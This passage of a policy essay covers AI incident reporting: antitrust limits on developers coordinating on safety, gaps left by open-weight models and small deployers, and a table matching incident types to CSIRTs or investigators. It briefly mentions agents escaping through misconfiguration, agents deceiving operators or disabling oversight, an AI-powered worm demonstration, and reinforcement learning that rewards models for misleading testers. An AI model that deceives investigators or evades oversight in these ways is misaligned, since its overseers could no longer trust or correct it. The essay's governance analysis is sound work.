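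In the essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Gold (2026) first reported, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing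 of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption and propose a structure for safety talks without one.

Antitrust experts mostly agree that Congress should not create a special antitrust exemption. The most common view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. Some experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already revising their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the new version should cover.

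The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new abilities, which is much riskier under antitrust law than sharing facts about a failure. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a badly configured connection let OpenAI's agents out, the two companies have not agreed to anything. The antitrust risk grows if they then discuss how long each should delay its next model. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument about a waiver suggests.

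An independent body can reduce the antitrust risk by collecting reports from each developer separately and sharing the technical lessons without the commercial details. Avin and colleagues made a similar point about outside auditors in 2021. Antitrust law is thus a modest reason to prefer an independent body to a club run by the developers, but it doesn't affect whether that body should be able to punish them.

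### Open models and small deployers

All of this depends on a large developer being able to see what its model is doing. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer has no logs and may not know the user exists. An AI safety body that inspected every frontier developer would learn nothing about these uses.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their October memo on New York's RAISE Act. The act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, which they think is the wrong test for agents. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. By those criteria, a model that was cheap to train but controls a clinic's computers might matter more than an expensive one that only answers questions.

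Their examples suggest this gap is already large. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. The worm was a research demonstration and the figures measure use, so neither shows how much harm such systems have caused.

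Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to the companies that adapt and use it. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Their remedies include reducing the burden of filing reports, setting standards for what a report contains, and documenting conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A small company using a model is unlikely to detect this behavior alone.

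The experience of CSIRTs carries over best here. There are thousands of possible reporters, so a bulletin can keep its sources anonymous. Most are victims or customers who need advice, and many could act on a warning at once by changing an agent's settings. Inspecting them all would be impractical. The Dutch municipal team's problems would probably recur, since a body can warn a clinic about a faulty agent only if somebody has recorded that the clinic uses it.

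### Which incidents suit which body

The table sorts AI incidents by who is likely to hold the evidence and what others can do with a warning. An "investigator with powers" is one that can demand records, question staff and examine the model, whether or not it can also impose fines.

| Incident | Who usually holds the evidence | What others can do quickly | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The developer, as victim | Look for the same intruder | CSIRT |
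| Software flaw in an AI product | The developer, users and outside researchers | Install a fix or switch off the feature | CSIRT |
| Criminal misuse of a model | The developer and the victims | Block the same accounts and methods | CSIRT, with the police |
| Harm from an open-weight model or a small deployer's agent | The victim and the deployer | Restrict or disconnect the agent | CSIRT |
| Agent escapes through a configuration mistake | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Check their own test environments | CSIRT for the warning, investigator for the cause |
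| Agent deceives its operator or disables oversight | Often only the developer | Search their own transcripts | Investigator with powers |
| Near miss inside a developer | A few of the developer's staff | Test the same safeguard | A body that can protect the report, with an investigator for serious cases |
| Dispute over what a model's behaviour means | The developer | Little until someone settles it | Investigator with powers |

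At first, nobody may know which row an incident belongs in. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. At that stage, the company needed the same help as any other victim of a cyber attack. A CSIRT could take the initial report in such cases and hand over to the investigator once the incident was traced to a developer.
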